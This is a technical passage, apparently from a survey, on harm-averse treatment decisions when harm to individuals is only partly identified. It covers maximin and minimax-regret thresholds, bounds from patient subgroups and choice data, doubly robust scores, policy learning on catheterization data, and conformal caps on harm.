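| Harm aversion λ | Assistant that knows the causal model | Maximin assistant that knows only the distributions |
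|---|---|---|
| Below 9.1 | Multiplies the stake by 20 | Multiplies the stake by 20 |
| 9.1 to 11.9 | Multiplies the stake by 20 | Leaves the investment alone |
| Above 11.9 | Adds $10 | Leaves the investment alone |

The maximin assistant doesn't take the $10 at any λ. When λ is small enough to make adding $10 acceptable, the gamble scores far higher, and ruling out the gamble takes a much larger λ than ruling out the $10. If the options are to leave the investment alone, add $10 or multiply the stake by 20, an assistant that minimizes its largest regret doesn't take the $10 either. It switches from the gamble to doing nothing at a λ of about 10.3.

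The robust rule brings back the failure that Richens and colleagues set out to remove. Their harm-penalized objective works because the causal model contains a fact that the distributions do not: Alice faces the same market whether or not the assistant makes the trade. An assistant that has to allow for every coupling discards that fact, so it must give the trade the same score as any other action with the same distribution of returns. One such action is selling her shares and buying others that rise when hers fall, which really would have an expected harm of $75.

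The proof of the general theorem about objectives that ignore counterfactuals also applies to the maximin score. It uses two environments with the same outcome distributions but different harms. The maximin score is the same in both, so it ranks the actions the same way and must get the ranking wrong in one of them.

The maximin assistant still does better than the one that penalizes variance, which cancels Alice's investment once its penalty is large enough. Cancelling returns a certain $80, so there is only one possible coupling with the default, and its expected harm is exactly $50.7. With a lower average return and a positive harm, it never beats leaving the investment alone. (Appendix H of Richens and colleagues has a sign error in this calculation, which as printed gives $30.7. It also gives the harm of shrinking the stake as about $60 times the fraction removed, where their own Theorem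 5 gives $108. Neither slip changes what the assistant chooses.)

### Where caution is cheap and where it is expensive

When each outcome is either good or bad, the maximin rule compares 1 + λ with the factor by which treatment raises the survival rate and the factor by which it lowers the death rate. λ* is therefore the larger factor minus 1. The table gives λ* for a range of survival rates, with a dash where the treatment lowers survival.

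| Survival without treatment (m0) | m1 = 0.1 | m1 = 0.3 | m1 = 0.5 | m1 = 0.7 | m1 = 0.9 | m1 = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9 | 29 | 49 | 69 | 89 | 98 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 89 |
| 0.3 | – | 0 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 6 | 69 |
| 0.5 | – | – | 0 | 0.67 | 4 | 49 |
| 0.7 | – | – | – | 0 | 2 | 29 |
| 0.9 | – | – | – | – | 0 | 9 |

The cautious rules give up little benefit in the top row and the right-hand column, where the survival rates keep the possible harm small. A doctor with λ = 10 would still give a drug that raises survival from 0.01 to 0.3, or from 0.7 to 0.99.

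A doctor who refuses treatment also gives up little benefit, even when the threshold is low, if the outcome is nearly certain with or without treatment. If treatment raises survival from 0.99 to 0.995, λ* is only 1, but refusing gives up only half a percentage point of survival. The range of possible harm is narrow in such cases, so her decision is close to the one she would make if she knew the true harm.

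The cautious rules give up the most benefit on modest improvements in the middle of the table, where outcomes are hard to predict under either action. An average effect of 0.2 has a threshold of 2 if survival rises from 0.1 to 0.3, but only 0.5 if it rises from 0.4 to 0.6. A drug that raises survival from 0.5 to 0.55 has a threshold of 0.11, although it would save one more patient in every 20.

Some of this is due to assuming the worst case. If Y0 and Y1 were independent, harm would be m0(1 − m1), and the threshold would be divided by the larger of m0 and 1 − m1, which raises it. When survival rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the threshold would be 1.33 instead of 0.67. Even independence is a pessimistic assumption if, as Sawant and Stensrud argue, healthier patients do better under either action.

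A maximin doctor treats at any baseline if the average effect exceeds λ/(2 + λ). Under minimax regret, this threshold falls to λ/(4 + λ). With λ = 2, the thresholds are 1/2 and 1/3. A maximin doctor with λ slightly above 2 refuses a treatment that raises survival from 0.25 to 0.75, even if it harms nobody. A minimax-regret doctor gives that treatment as long as λ is below 4. To do better, a doctor needs to know something about the coupling, or something about her patients that predicts their outcomes.

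## Information and assumptions that narrow the range of harm

A doctor can narrow the range of harm without new assumptions by recording facts about her patients before treatment, such as age or stage of disease. She calculates the usual bounds on harm within each group of similar patients, then averages them over the groups. Any other way of narrowing the range requires an assumption, which trial data can sometimes refute but never confirm.

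### Groups of similar patients

Suppose the patients in the running example come from two groups of equal size. The treatment raises survival from 0.1 to 0.7 in group A and leaves it at 0.9 in group B.

| | Survival untreated | Survival treated | Largest possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Group B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Everyone, averaging the two groups | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
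| Everyone, ignoring the groups | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The treatment can kill at most the 0.1 of group A who would survive without it and the 0.1 of group B who die on it. Harm in the whole population is therefore at most 0.1, and the refusal threshold for treating everyone rises from λ = 1.5 to λ = 3. If the doctor treats only group A, she keeps the whole gain of 0.3 and harms at most 0.05 of the population, so a maximin doctor would do this up to λ = 6.

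Calculating the limits on harm within each group and then averaging them never widens the range. The upper limit in each group is the smaller of m0 and 1 − m1, so its average cannot exceed the average of m0 or the average of 1 − m1. The lower limit in each group is the larger of 0 and m0 − m1, so its average is at least 0 and at least the average of m0 − m1. Kallus proves that the averaged limits are sharp.

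Splitting patients into groups lowers the upper limit on the harm rate only if m0 + m1 is below 1 in some groups and above 1 in others. It raises the lower limit only if the treatment helps some groups on average and hurts others. Two groups are therefore enough to reach either sharp limit, as *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) proves. Finer groups can still improve decisions, because the doctor can treat one group and not another.

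A fact about patients can be useful even if it doesn't predict how much a drug helps them. A maximin doctor refuses a drug that raises survival from 0.5 to 0.55 if her λ is above 0.11. Suppose a blood test splits the patients into two equal groups, and the drug raises survival from 0.1 to 0.15 in the first and from 0.9 to 0.95 in the second. The gain is the same in both groups, but she now refuses only if her λ is above 0.5 in the first group and above 1 in the second, because the test makes outcomes more predictable.

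Comparing groups can also show that a change harms someone. Kallus reanalyses an experiment that offered unemployed people in France standard benefits, publicly run counselling or privately run counselling, and recorded whether they found work within six months. Switching from private to public counselling raises re-employment slightly on average, so it may harm nobody, judging by the average alone. When the analysis includes participants' characteristics, the lower limit on harm and its entire confidence interval are above zero, so some people must lose out from the switch. Kallus suggests looking for them first in the groups with a negative average effect, since the lower limit is the average loss in those groups.

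These calculations require treatment to be random among similar patients, which a randomized trial ensures. With hospital records, the analyst has to assume that nothing unrecorded influences both the choice of treatment and the outcome.

### The treatment patients would choose

Records of patients who chose their own treatment can add information to a trial. Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, give the example of a drug that makes no difference to survival on average. A trial cannot show whether the drug affects nobody or saves some patients and kills as many others. But if patients who are free to choose survive more or less often than patients in the trial, the drug must affect some of them.

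The figures for men and women in the main example come from comparing trial results with outcomes among people who chose whether to take the drug. In the trial, the drug raises survival from 21% to 49% in both sexes. Outside the trial, 70% of each sex take it. Among these men, 70% survive whether they take it or not. Among the women, 27% of those who take it survive, compared with 70% of those who decline.

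Out of 100 men who choose freely, 49 take the drug and survive, and 21 decline it and survive. The trial shows that 49 in 100 would survive if all took it. The men who choose the drug account for all 49, so no man who declines it would survive on it. Similarly, 21 in 100 would survive if nobody took it, and the men who decline account for all of them. Giving the drug to all 100 men would therefore save 49 and kill 21.

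Among 100 women, about 19 choose the drug and survive, and 21 decline it and survive. If no one took it, only those 21 would survive, so the drug kills none of the women who choose it. If all 100 took it, 49 would survive, and only 19 of them are women who choose it. The other 30 must be all the women who decline it, so the drug wouldn't kill any of them either.

| | Share of their sex | Survive if treated | Survive if untreated |
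|---|---|---|---|
| Men who would take the drug | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Men who would decline it | 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Women who would take the drug | 0.7 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Women who would decline it | 0.3 | 1 | 0.70 |

The patient's intended choice thus works like any other fact about her, except that the analyst has to find some of the survival rates by subtraction. Let g be the share who do well when free to choose. Write D₁ and D₀ for the shares who choose the default and do well or badly, and T₁ and T₀ for the shares who choose the alternative and do well or badly. Averaging the usual limits over the two groups gives

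max(0, m0 − m1, g − m1, m0 − g) ≤ h ≤ min(m0, 1 − m1, D₁ + T₀, m0 − m1 + D₀ + T₁).

Tian and Pearl obtained these bounds by linear programming. For the men, g − m1 and m0 are both 0.21, so the range is a single number. For the women, the last term on the right is zero.

The trial and the records are more informative together than either is alone. With the records but no trial, the limits are 0 and D₁ + T₀, as Bellot and Dhir note, so the upper limit for the men is 0.42. But the records add nothing to the trial if patients' choices are unrelated to how they would fare. The extra information comes from a relationship between the two, which statisticians call confounding and normally try to remove.

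The method assumes that patients in the records and in the trial come from the same population and receive the same drug. The data can partly test this assumption, because m1 must be at least T₁ and at most T₁ plus the share who choose the default. For the men, m1 and T₁ are both 0.49, so a survival rate of 48% among treated men in the trial would have contradicted the records. Real data will rarely fall at this limit, so they will usually leave a range of possible harm.

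### Do these data require counterfactual reasoning?

Mueller and Pearl argue that only a counterfactual analysis would detect the harm to men. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, object that the comparison is uneven, because Mueller and Pearl use the patients' choices only in the counterfactual analysis. An interventionist analysis, which considers only average outcomes under each action, can use them too, and it then gives an average effect on survival of −0.7 among men who would decline the drug. If a doctor treats only the men who would choose the drug, it harms nobody and 70% of all men survive, compared with 49% if she treats every man. She would therefore prefer this policy even without any aversion to harm.

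Sarvet and Stensrud prove that, under Mueller and Pearl's minimal assumptions, counterfactual and interventionist analyses always agree on whether a treatment is harmful. This is probably because the lower bound on harm is above zero only if the average effect is negative in at least one group, and an interventionist analysis can detect that negative effect.

Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, would ignore the records and treat any man when the doctor does not know what the patient would choose, for example because the patient is unconscious, since the average effect is 0.28. They object that weighing benefit against harm can lead to the opposite decision and so to fewer recoveries. They find the same problem in a variant where the data give only ranges, even if the doctor uses the midpoints of those ranges. A harm-averse doctor uses these midpoints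 under the minimax-regret rule without a lottery.

Their arithmetic is correct. A doctor with λ = 2 who knows the harm to men withholds the drug from all of them, and 28 more of every 100 men die. But a harm-averse doctor has accepted that she will sometimes save fewer people in order to kill fewer, so this is an objection to her values. Sarvet and Stensrud's objection is more useful to her, because it implies that she should find out what each patient would choose.

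### Assuming that the treatment never harms

The simplest assumption is monotonicity, which here means that nobody does worse with the treatment than without it. Harm is then zero, the smallest value consistent with the data when the treatment helps on average. A maximin doctor then treats if τ is at least zero, for any value of her λ.

Data can refute monotonicity. If the treatment lowers survival in any group, or if records of patients' choices raise the lower limit on harm above zero, the treatment must harm someone. The French counselling data and the data on men in Mueller and Pearl's example both refute it. But data can't confirm monotonicity, since treatments 1 and 2 in the running example produce identical trial results and only treatment 1 is monotone.

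Monotonicity means that treatment harms no one, so a doctor who assumes it leaves no uncertainty about harm for the cautious rules to address. Kallus makes this point about earlier work on deciding who should get help first, which assumes a known limit, possibly zero, on the share of people harmed. He considers the assumption appropriate for that work's purpose.

A limit above zero is easier to defend than a limit of zero. Suppose pharmacologists are confident that the drug in the running example cannot kill more than 5% of patients. The maximin doctor can then use 0.05 in place of 0.2, which raises the refusal threshold from 1.5 to 6. Her guarantee on benefit and harm is then only as reliable as the pharmacologists' judgement.

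### Assuming how the two outcomes are related

A stronger approach is to assume one coupling, such as matched ranks or independence. This reduces the range to a single number, which in the running example is 0 for matched ranks and 0.1 for independence. A trial can't test the assumption, because for every coupling, some causal model reproduces the trial's results exactly.

The assumption matters a great deal when outcomes follow a normal distribution. If ρ is the correlation between one patient's two outcomes, the difference between them has variance σ0² + σ1² − 2ρσ0σ1, and the earlier formula gives the expected harm. The table assumes that both standard deviations are 1 and the average effect is 0.5.

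| Correlation ρ | Expected harm | Refusal threshold |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 0.35 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.03 | 17 |
| 1 | 0 | none |

The meaning of an independence assumption depends on which facts about patients the analyst has recorded, so the assumption isn't neutral. If Y0 and Y1 are independent in the whole population, harm in the example with groups A and B is 0.1. If they are independent within each group, harm is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.06. The two assumptions can't both be true here. Patients in group B are more likely to survive with or without treatment, so independence within each group makes Y0 and Y1 positively correlated in the whole population.

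*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* assumes, for both Russian roulette and bail decisions, that the outcomes under the two possible choices are independent. That is true of two spins of a revolver, but an arrestee's job, family and habits influence what he does under either bail decision. The paper's figure of 12% for arrestees who would be rearrested only under cash bail is therefore probably too high.

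A weaker assumption is that the two outcomes are not negatively related, so that patients who would do well without treatment are at least as likely as others to do well with it. Harm is then at most m0(1 − m1), the value it would have if the outcomes were independent. This bound halves the upper limit in the running example and raises the refusal threshold to 3. The assumption is often plausible in medicine, but a trial still cannot test it.

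### Knowing how the action works

Sometimes the coupling follows from how an action works. Alice's assistant may know that Y1 = Y0 + 10 in every case, and a doctor may know that the new box holds the same pills. A trial could refute the assistant's claim if the distribution of returns with the extra $10 differed from that of the ordinary returns shifted up by $10. But a match wouldn't confirm the claim, because a trade that does well when Alice would otherwise have done badly, and badly when she would have done well, can produce the same distribution.

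Partial knowledge also narrows the range of harm. Suppose a trade gains $10 on average, and the assistant knows only that it can never leave Alice more than $2 worse off. Expected harm is then at most $2, so the refusal threshold is at least 5, compared with 0.13 when the assistant knows only the distributions. A limit on how much an action can harm one person may be easier to justify than a complete causal model.

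### Changing the preference instead

A decision-maker could also give up preferences that depend on the coupling. Koch and Imai (2025) identify these preferences in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*. They call a loss additive if it is a sum of terms that each depend on the decision and only one potential outcome, plus an optional term that can depend on all the potential outcomes but not on the decision.

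They prove that if treatment is assigned at random among similar people, the data identify the difference in expected loss between any two policies if and only if the loss is additive. Using an additive loss thus amounts to disregarding how a person's potential outcomes combine.

For two actions and binary outcomes, a simple swap shows why additivity is necessary. Take one patient who would survive either way and one who would die either way. Replace them with one patient whom the treatment saves and one whom it kills. In both pairs, one patient survives if treated and one survives if untreated, so the trial data don't change. The value of treating the first pair must therefore equal the value of treating the second. In the utility table of Ben-Michael and colleagues, this requires

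−2c = u_g − u_l − 2c,

so u_g = u_l and λ = 0. With two actions, an additive preference leaves no room for harm aversion.

Koch and Imai prove more generally that, with two actions, every additive loss ranks policies the same way as some ordinary loss, which depends only on the decision and the outcome that follows it. A doctor can still express caution by adding a penalty for treatment or by counting every death after treatment, whatever caused it, as worse than a death without treatment.

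Monotonicity has the opposite effect. It rules out the swap, which creates a patient whom the treatment kills. Koch and Imai show that if outcomes are binary and no one does worse as the decision moves up a fixed order, every loss is additive for the kinds of people the assumption allows. The data then identify the effect of any preference on the decision, but there is no harm left to penalize.

With three or more actions, an additive loss can still reflect some concern for counterfactuals. In an example from Koch and Imai, a judge can release, supervise or detain an arrestee, and detention always prevents crime. To capture the judge's regret at being too strict, the loss includes a penalty for detaining or supervising someone who would have committed no crime under a more lenient decision. Each penalty depends on one potential outcome at a time, so the loss is additive.

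If release and detention were the only options, the judge could replace the penalty for needless detention with an equal reward for each released person who commits no crime. This reward depends only on what actually happens. The replacement fails once supervision is available. Suppose needless supervision carries a penalty of 0.1 and needless detention a penalty of 0.2. Subtracting 0.2 from every option's penalty whenever the arrestee would have committed no crime if released removes the penalty for detention. But supervision then carries a reward of 0.1 for the same arrestees, which still depends on what they would have done if released.

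No ordinary loss can express this judge's preference, yet randomized data are enough to act on it. But additivity excludes the harm to the public when a released person commits a crime that supervision would have prevented, because that harm depends on two of his potential outcomes together. It also excludes the preference for treatment 1 over treatment 2. Both have a survival rate of 0.8, so an additive loss can rank one above the other only by assigning a different loss to the drug itself or to its outcomes, and that difference would apply whether or not the drug kills anyone.

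## Learning the rules from finite data

The rules so far take the survival rates m0 and m1 as known, but a doctor has only estimates of them, and errors in those estimates carry over to the refusal threshold λ*. *Safe Individualized Treatment Rules with Controllable Harm Rates* (Wu, Jiang and Luo, 2025) cites the PROWESS trial, which randomized 1,690 patients with severe sepsis to test the drug Xigris. The 28-day death rate was 31% in the control group and 25% on the drug. When most patients survive either way, λ* is the death rate without the drug divided by the death rate with it, minus 1, which here is 0.31/0.25 − 1 = 0.24. Since λ* is a relative risk minus 1, its confidence interval follows from the usual one for a relative risk. If the two arms were equal in size, the 95% interval for λ* runs from about 0.06 to 0.45. A maximin doctor with λ = 0.2 would give the drug based on the point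 estimate, but the interval includes values below 0.2, so the trial is too small to show that this is the right decision.

A policy that depends on patients' characteristics requires estimates of survival with and without treatment for every kind of patient, and each estimate soon rests on few patients. Splitting patients into many small groups also biases the estimated range of harm. Suppose that in every group the survival rate is 50% with a drug and 50% without it, so the drug could harm anywhere from 0% to 50% of patients. An analyst splits the trial into groups of ten treated and ten untreated patients, calculates the range in each group and averages the results. The upper limit in each group is the smaller of two noisy estimates, so its average is too low, at about 41%. The average lower limit is too high, at about 9%, because treated patients do worse by chance in many groups. The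 analyst would therefore conclude that the drug harms at least 9% of patients, when it may harm none.

### Scores that correct their own errors

The standard remedy has two ingredients. An outcome model predicts a patient's chance of survival under each action from her characteristics, and a propensity model predicts her chance d of receiving the treatment. In a randomized trial, d is known. Each patient then gets two scores, one for each potential outcome. If she was treated and had outcome Y, her scores are

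Γ1 = m̂1 + (Y − m̂1)/d and Γ0 = m̂0,

where the hats mark the model's predictions. If she was untreated, they are

Γ1 = m̂1 and Γ0 = m̂0 + (Y − m̂0)/(1 − d).

Each score starts from the prediction and adds a correction when the relevant outcome was observed. The correction is larger for patients who were unlikely to receive the action they did, because they represent similar patients who did not receive it. A single score can be below 0 or above 1, and only averages are meaningful.

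The table below gives the scores for the running example, with half of the patients treated and correct predictions of 0.5 and 0.8. We use the last column later to choose a policy.

| Patient | Share of patients | Γ1 | Γ0 | Weight at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated, survived | 0.40 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Treated, died | 0.10 | −0.8 | 0.5 | −3.1 |
| Untreated, survived | 0.25 | 0.8 | 1.5 | −0.9 |
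| Untreated, died | 0.25 | 0.8 | −0.5 | 1.1 |

Γ1 averages 0.8 and Γ0 averages 0.5, as they should. If the outcome model had wrongly predicted 0.6 for treated patients, the four values of Γ1 would be 1.4, −0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, and their average would still be 0.8. If d were wrong but the predictions were right, the corrections would average zero. Statisticians call such scores doubly robust because their average is right if either model is right.

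### Confidence intervals for the share of people harmed

Kallus uses these scores to estimate the lower and upper limits on harm. A patient's upper limit is m0 if m0 + m1 is below 1, and 1 − m1 otherwise. The analyst estimates which case applies to each patient, then averages over all patients, using Γ0 for those in the first case and 1 − Γ1 for the rest. For the lower limit, the analyst averages Γ0 − Γ1 over the patients whose survival the treatment seems to lower, counting everyone else as zero. The analyst makes these choices for each patient with models fitted to other patients (cross-fitting), so that the same chance error cannot affect both the choice and the average.

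Cross-fitting removes the bias that produced the false 9%. If the analyst puts a patient on the wrong side, she averages the larger number instead of the smaller one, and the upper limit comes out too high. If she picks the wrong patients for the lower limit, it comes out too low. Both mistakes can only widen the estimated range.

Kallus proves that this holds even when one of the two models is also wrong, as long as the other is accurate. In a trial, the propensity is known, so a poor outcome model only reduces precision. This is why he could use simple linear regressions in the French counselling study.

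The confidence intervals have the stated coverage if each model's error shrinks a little faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the number of patients. This rate is slow, since halving the error takes 16 times as much data, and flexible machine-learning methods can often achieve it. The intervals describe the population that the experiment enrolled. If the people it left out differ in ways nobody recorded, the share harmed among them could fall outside the intervals.

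### From scores to a policy

Ben-Michael and colleagues use the same scores to learn whom to treat. Their algorithm for a harm-averse doctor who follows the maximin rule has four steps.

1. Fit the outcome and propensity models and calculate every patient's scores, with cross-fitting.
2. Classify each kind of patient by whether m0 + m1 is at least 1. The analyst can compare the model's predictions or train a classifier directly on the scores.
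3. Combine each patient's two scores into one weight.
4. Among the policies allowed, choose the one whose treated patients have the highest total weight.

With u_g = 1, u_l = 1 + λ and no cost of treatment, the weight is

Γ1 − (1 + λ)Γ0, if m0 + m1 is below 1,

(1 + λ)Γ1 − Γ0 − λ, otherwise.

These are the maximin rule's worst-case gains from treating, computed from scores instead of the true survival rates. The weights in the table average 0.1, which equals τ − λ·h_hi = 0.3 − 0.2.

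A patient's own weight does not show whether she should have been treated, because it depends on whether she happened to survive, which nobody knows when deciding. The policy can use only characteristics recorded before the decision, and the analyst usually restricts it further, for example to a short decision tree that doctors can read. The fourth step is then a weighted classification problem, which existing software can solve.

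The minimax-regret rule needs more classifiers because its weight depends on whether treatment is better in all, some, or none of the compatible models. With a positive λ and no cost, the weights in terms of the true survival rates are as follows.

| Treatment is better than the default | Maximin weight | Regret weight |
|---|---|---|
| in every compatible model | τ − λ·h_hi | τ |
| in some but not all | τ − λ·h_hi | 2τ − λ·h_hi |
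| in none | τ − λ·h_hi | τ − λ·h_hi |

To tell the rows apart, the analyst must estimate the sign of τ, the maximin decision, and whether m0 + m1 is above or below 1. If treatment has a cost, she needs a fourth classifier.

The table also shows that the halving result can fail when a policy must make the same decision for several groups. When every group can have its own decision, minimax regret with harm aversion λ is the same as maximin with λ/2. Suppose treatment raises survival from 0.1 to 0.7 in one group and from 0.5 to 0.55 in another of equal size, and the policy must make one decision for both. With λ = 2, treating has a largest regret of 0 in the first group and 0.85 in the second, while withholding has 0.6 and 0.05. These regrets sum to 0.85 for treating and 0.65 for withholding, so a minimax-regret doctor withholds. For a maximin doctor with λ = 1, the worst-case gains from treating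 are 0.5 and −0.4, which sum to 0.1, so she treats.

### What the error bounds depend on

Theorem 4.1 of Ben-Michael and colleagues limits how much worse a learned maximin policy can be, in the worst case over compatible models, than the best policy of the permitted kind. For a harm-averse doctor, the excess loss is at most

2U·[((6 + η)/η)·(2R + t/√n) + E] + (u_l − u_g)·[R₊ + t/(2√n)]

with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−t²/2), which is 95% when t is about 2.72. U is a constant that depends on the utilities. (The paper prints the coefficient u_g − u_l, because it writes out the proof for people who mind harm less than missed benefit. For a harm-averse doctor that number is negative, and a worse classifier would seem to improve the bound, so the sign must change.)

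R measures how easily the permitted policies can fit noise. It is based on how well the best permitted policy could match labels assigned to the patients by coin flips. The match can be close if the class allows very detailed rules, but is little better than chance if it allows only short ones. For many classes, R shrinks like 1/√n, so four times the data halves it.

η is the smallest chance that any kind of patient has of receiving each option. When some patients almost always get the treatment, the data contain little about how they fare without it. The factor (6 + η)/η is 13 when η is 0.5 and 61 when it is 0.1.

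E is the propensity model's error times the outcome model's error, summed over the two actions. If both errors are 0.1, their product is 0.01. In a trial, the propensity error is zero, so E is zero.

R₊ is the error from putting patients on the wrong side of m0 + m1 = 1, and it arises only in harm-averse (or harm-tolerant) learning. Misclassifying a patient overstates their largest possible harm by the gap between m0 and 1 − m1, which is |m0 + m1 − 1|, so mistakes near the boundary add almost no error. In the running example, a mistake would raise the largest possible harm from 0.2 to 0.5. The coefficient u_l − u_g equals λ when u_g is 1, so the error matters more to a more harm-averse doctor.

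The policy class can be simple because the theorem compares the learned policy only with other policies in that class. The classifier class needs to be flexible enough to capture the boundary, because R₊ compares the classifier with the truth and more data cannot remove the error from a class that is too simple.

A margin condition makes R₊ shrink faster. It requires that the share of patients with |m0 + m1 − 1| below any distance s is at most C·s^α, so that few patients are close to the boundary when α is large. Suppose the outcome model is never wrong by more than ε. It can misclassify only patients within 2ε of the boundary, who make up at most C(2ε)^α of the total, and each mistake costs at most 2ε. Hence

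R₊ ≤ C(2ε)^(1+α).

With C = 1, α = 1 and ε = 0.05, the classifier adds at most 0.01. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly uses a margin condition to limit the harm rate of a policy learned from outcomes minus an estimated harm penalty.

Theorem 4.2 gives the bound for the minimax-regret rule. It adds the error in the sign of τ, with each mistake weighted by |τ|, and twice the excess losses of the two policies that the algorithm uses as classifiers. One policy is judged against never treating and the other against always treating. The bound is therefore larger, but that alone doesn't prove that the rule is harder to learn in practice.

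The bounds are useful for showing how errors shrink as the sample grows, but much less useful for judging how large the errors are. With the 5,735 patients in the catheterization study, the bound is still about 0.93 even in the best case for η, with U = 1 and every term dropped except t/√n in the first bracket. That is close to 1, the most that any treatment could raise survival.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also ran simulations with samples of 100 to 10,000, in which they knew how many patients each treatment harmed. When causing a death was exactly as bad as failing to prevent one, the learned policy's regret kept falling as the sample grew. When one was worse than the other, regret fell and then levelled off, because more patients cannot narrow the range of possible harm.

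### Right heart catheterization

The main application uses the catheterization records from a controversial 1996 study by Connors and colleagues. Doctors used the procedure on 2,184 of the 5,735 patients. It can save a life only by leading to better treatment, and it carries its own risks. The outcome is 30-day survival.

Nobody randomized the procedure, so Ben-Michael and colleagues assume that, among patients with the same 66 recorded characteristics, the doctors' choices were unrelated to how patients would fare. They estimate that the procedure raises 30-day mortality by 4.5 points, with a standard error of 1.2 points. If doctors tended to use the procedure on patients who looked sicker in ways that no one recorded, the estimates of m0 and m1 are wrong, and so are the limits on harm. The range of harm allows for every coupling of Y0 and Y1, but not for bias from these unrecorded differences.

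The analysis sets u_g = 1 and varies u_l from 0.5 to 2, so λ ranges from −0.5 to 1. This covers only mild harm aversion compared with the values of 10 and 100 that Richens and colleagues tried. The comparison policy for a harm-averse doctor is never to use the procedure, which gives the maximin rule, and for a harm-tolerant doctor it is always to use the procedure. A second set of policies minimizes regret against the informed decision-maker's policy, which the paper calls the oracle.

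The first policies assign catheterization to patients whose estimated chance of surviving two months is below a cutoff, with separate cutoffs for patients with and without a do-not-resuscitate order.

| | Compared with a constant policy | Compared with the oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Harm and missed benefit equally bad (u_l = 1) | Patients without an order, if their chance is below 50% | The same |
| Harm counts half (u_l = 0.5) | Almost all patients without an order and most with one | Higher cutoff without an order, nobody with one |
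| Harm counts more (u_l rising to 2) | Cutoff falls until nobody gets the procedure | Cutoff falls, but some patients still get it |

The single cutoff has a cost. Among patients without an order, the estimated effect on survival is positive below a 50% chance and again above 80%, and no single cutoff can select both groups. (The paper describes the patients who still get the procedure under the oracle comparison at u_l = 2 as having an order. It presumably means patients without one, since the same method gives it to nobody with an order even when harm counts half.)

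Ben-Michael and colleagues then learn three-level decision trees using the ten clinical variables that best predict who benefits. As before, the share of patients who get the procedure changes as u_l moves away from 1 in either direction, and it changes less when the comparison is with the oracle.

The earlier limits of 25% and 30% come from the trees that use a constant comparison. The table adds the tree that weighs harm and missed benefit equally.

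| Policy | Could miss a useful procedure | Could receive a harmful one |
|---|---|---|
| Almost nobody gets it | up to 25% of patients | almost none |
| Tree with u_l = u_g | just over 18% | up to 6% |
| Almost everybody gets it | almost none | up to 30% |

Compared with giving the procedure to almost nobody, the middle tree removes about 7 points of possible missed benefit and adds 6 points of possible harm. Giving it to almost everybody removes another 18 points of possible missed benefit and adds another 24 points of possible harm. The middle tree also has the lowest expected mortality of the three, and giving the procedure to almost everybody has the highest.

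These limits are probably looser than they need to be. The trees split on only ten variables, and the algorithm determines which side of m0 + m1 = 1 a patient is on from those ten alone. The scores include all 66 characteristics to adjust for the doctors' choices. Using all 66 to calculate the limits on harm as well could narrow the ranges but not widen them, and the tree could stay just as short.

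### Learning under a cap on harm

A hospital that caps harm instead of penalizing it risks exceeding the cap by accident. Li and colleagues, who maximize the average outcome under such a cap, prove that their estimate of the upper bound on harm is consistent and approximately normal in large samples. The average outcome of the learned policy also approaches that of the best permitted policy as the data grow, whether or not the policies have a fixed number of parameters. These are large-sample results, so a policy learned from a small sample could still exceed the cap.

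Wu and colleagues offer three ways to estimate a capped policy when harm is only known within a range. An analyst can use the largest possible harm, or a quantile of it, or experts' judgement about the correlation ρ between the two potential outcomes. With binary outcomes,

h = m0(1 − m1) − ρ·√(m0(1 − m0)·m1(1 − m1)),

which is 0.1 − 0.2ρ in the running example. If experts are confident that ρ is at least 0.2, harm is at most 0.06 and the refusal threshold rises from 1.5 to 5. The trial also limits what the experts can claim, since a ρ above 0.5 would make harm negative.

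The paper also suggests choosing a harm aversion by calculating what share of patients each value would harm, because most people find a share easier to judge. For a doctor who puts weight w_b on benefit and w_h on harm, its formula gives a harm aversion of w_h/(w_b − w_h), which makes sense only if benefit weighs more than harm. The correct value is w_h/w_b − 1, just as λ is u_l/u_g − 1. If the doctor counts harm twice as heavily as benefit, the correct value is 1, but the paper's formula gives −2.

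*Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* caps harm using randomized experiments of any size, without assuming anything about how outcomes depend on characteristics. For each new person, the method tests the hypothesis that treatment would harm her and recommends treatment only if the p-value is at most the cap α. Nobody can observe harm directly, so the test uses a stand-in. Anyone whom treatment harms would have a bad outcome if treated and a good one if untreated. The treated people with bad outcomes therefore include everyone in the treated group who was harmed, and the untreated people with good outcomes include everyone in the untreated group whom treatment would have harmed. Both sets also include other people, so the method uses whichever gives the closer stand-in for each kind of person. Roughly, the p-value is small when few people with the stand-in outcome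 looked as safe to treat as the new person does.

If the outcome model behind the scores is poor, the policy treats fewer of the right people but still satisfies the cap. If the model becomes accurate as the data grow, average welfare approaches the best that any policy can achieve while keeping worst-case harm below α. With non-randomized data, the cap holds only approximately, in large samples, and only if either the propensity model or the outcome model is right. The paper applies the method to an experiment with an AI intervention meant to reduce belief in conspiracy theories.

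The cap limits the probability that a new person from the whole population is both treated and harmed, so the harm rate among treated people can be higher. If α = 0.05 and the policy treats 10% of people, up to half of those treated could be harmed. The probability is also an average over the experiments that might have been run, so one unlucky experiment can produce a policy that harms more than 5% of people.

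### Policies that target a quantile

In *Policy Learning with Distributional Welfare*, Cui and Han (2023) replace the average effect with a quantile of the individual effects, Y1 − Y0, among people with the same characteristics. They argue that an average can lead to undesirable decisions when effects vary widely, for example when a few people gain enormously. A prudent policy-maker would pick a low quantile, such as the 10th percentile, and treat only if even people near the bottom gain. Cui and Han call a policy-maker negligent for picking a high quantile and so considering only the people who do best.

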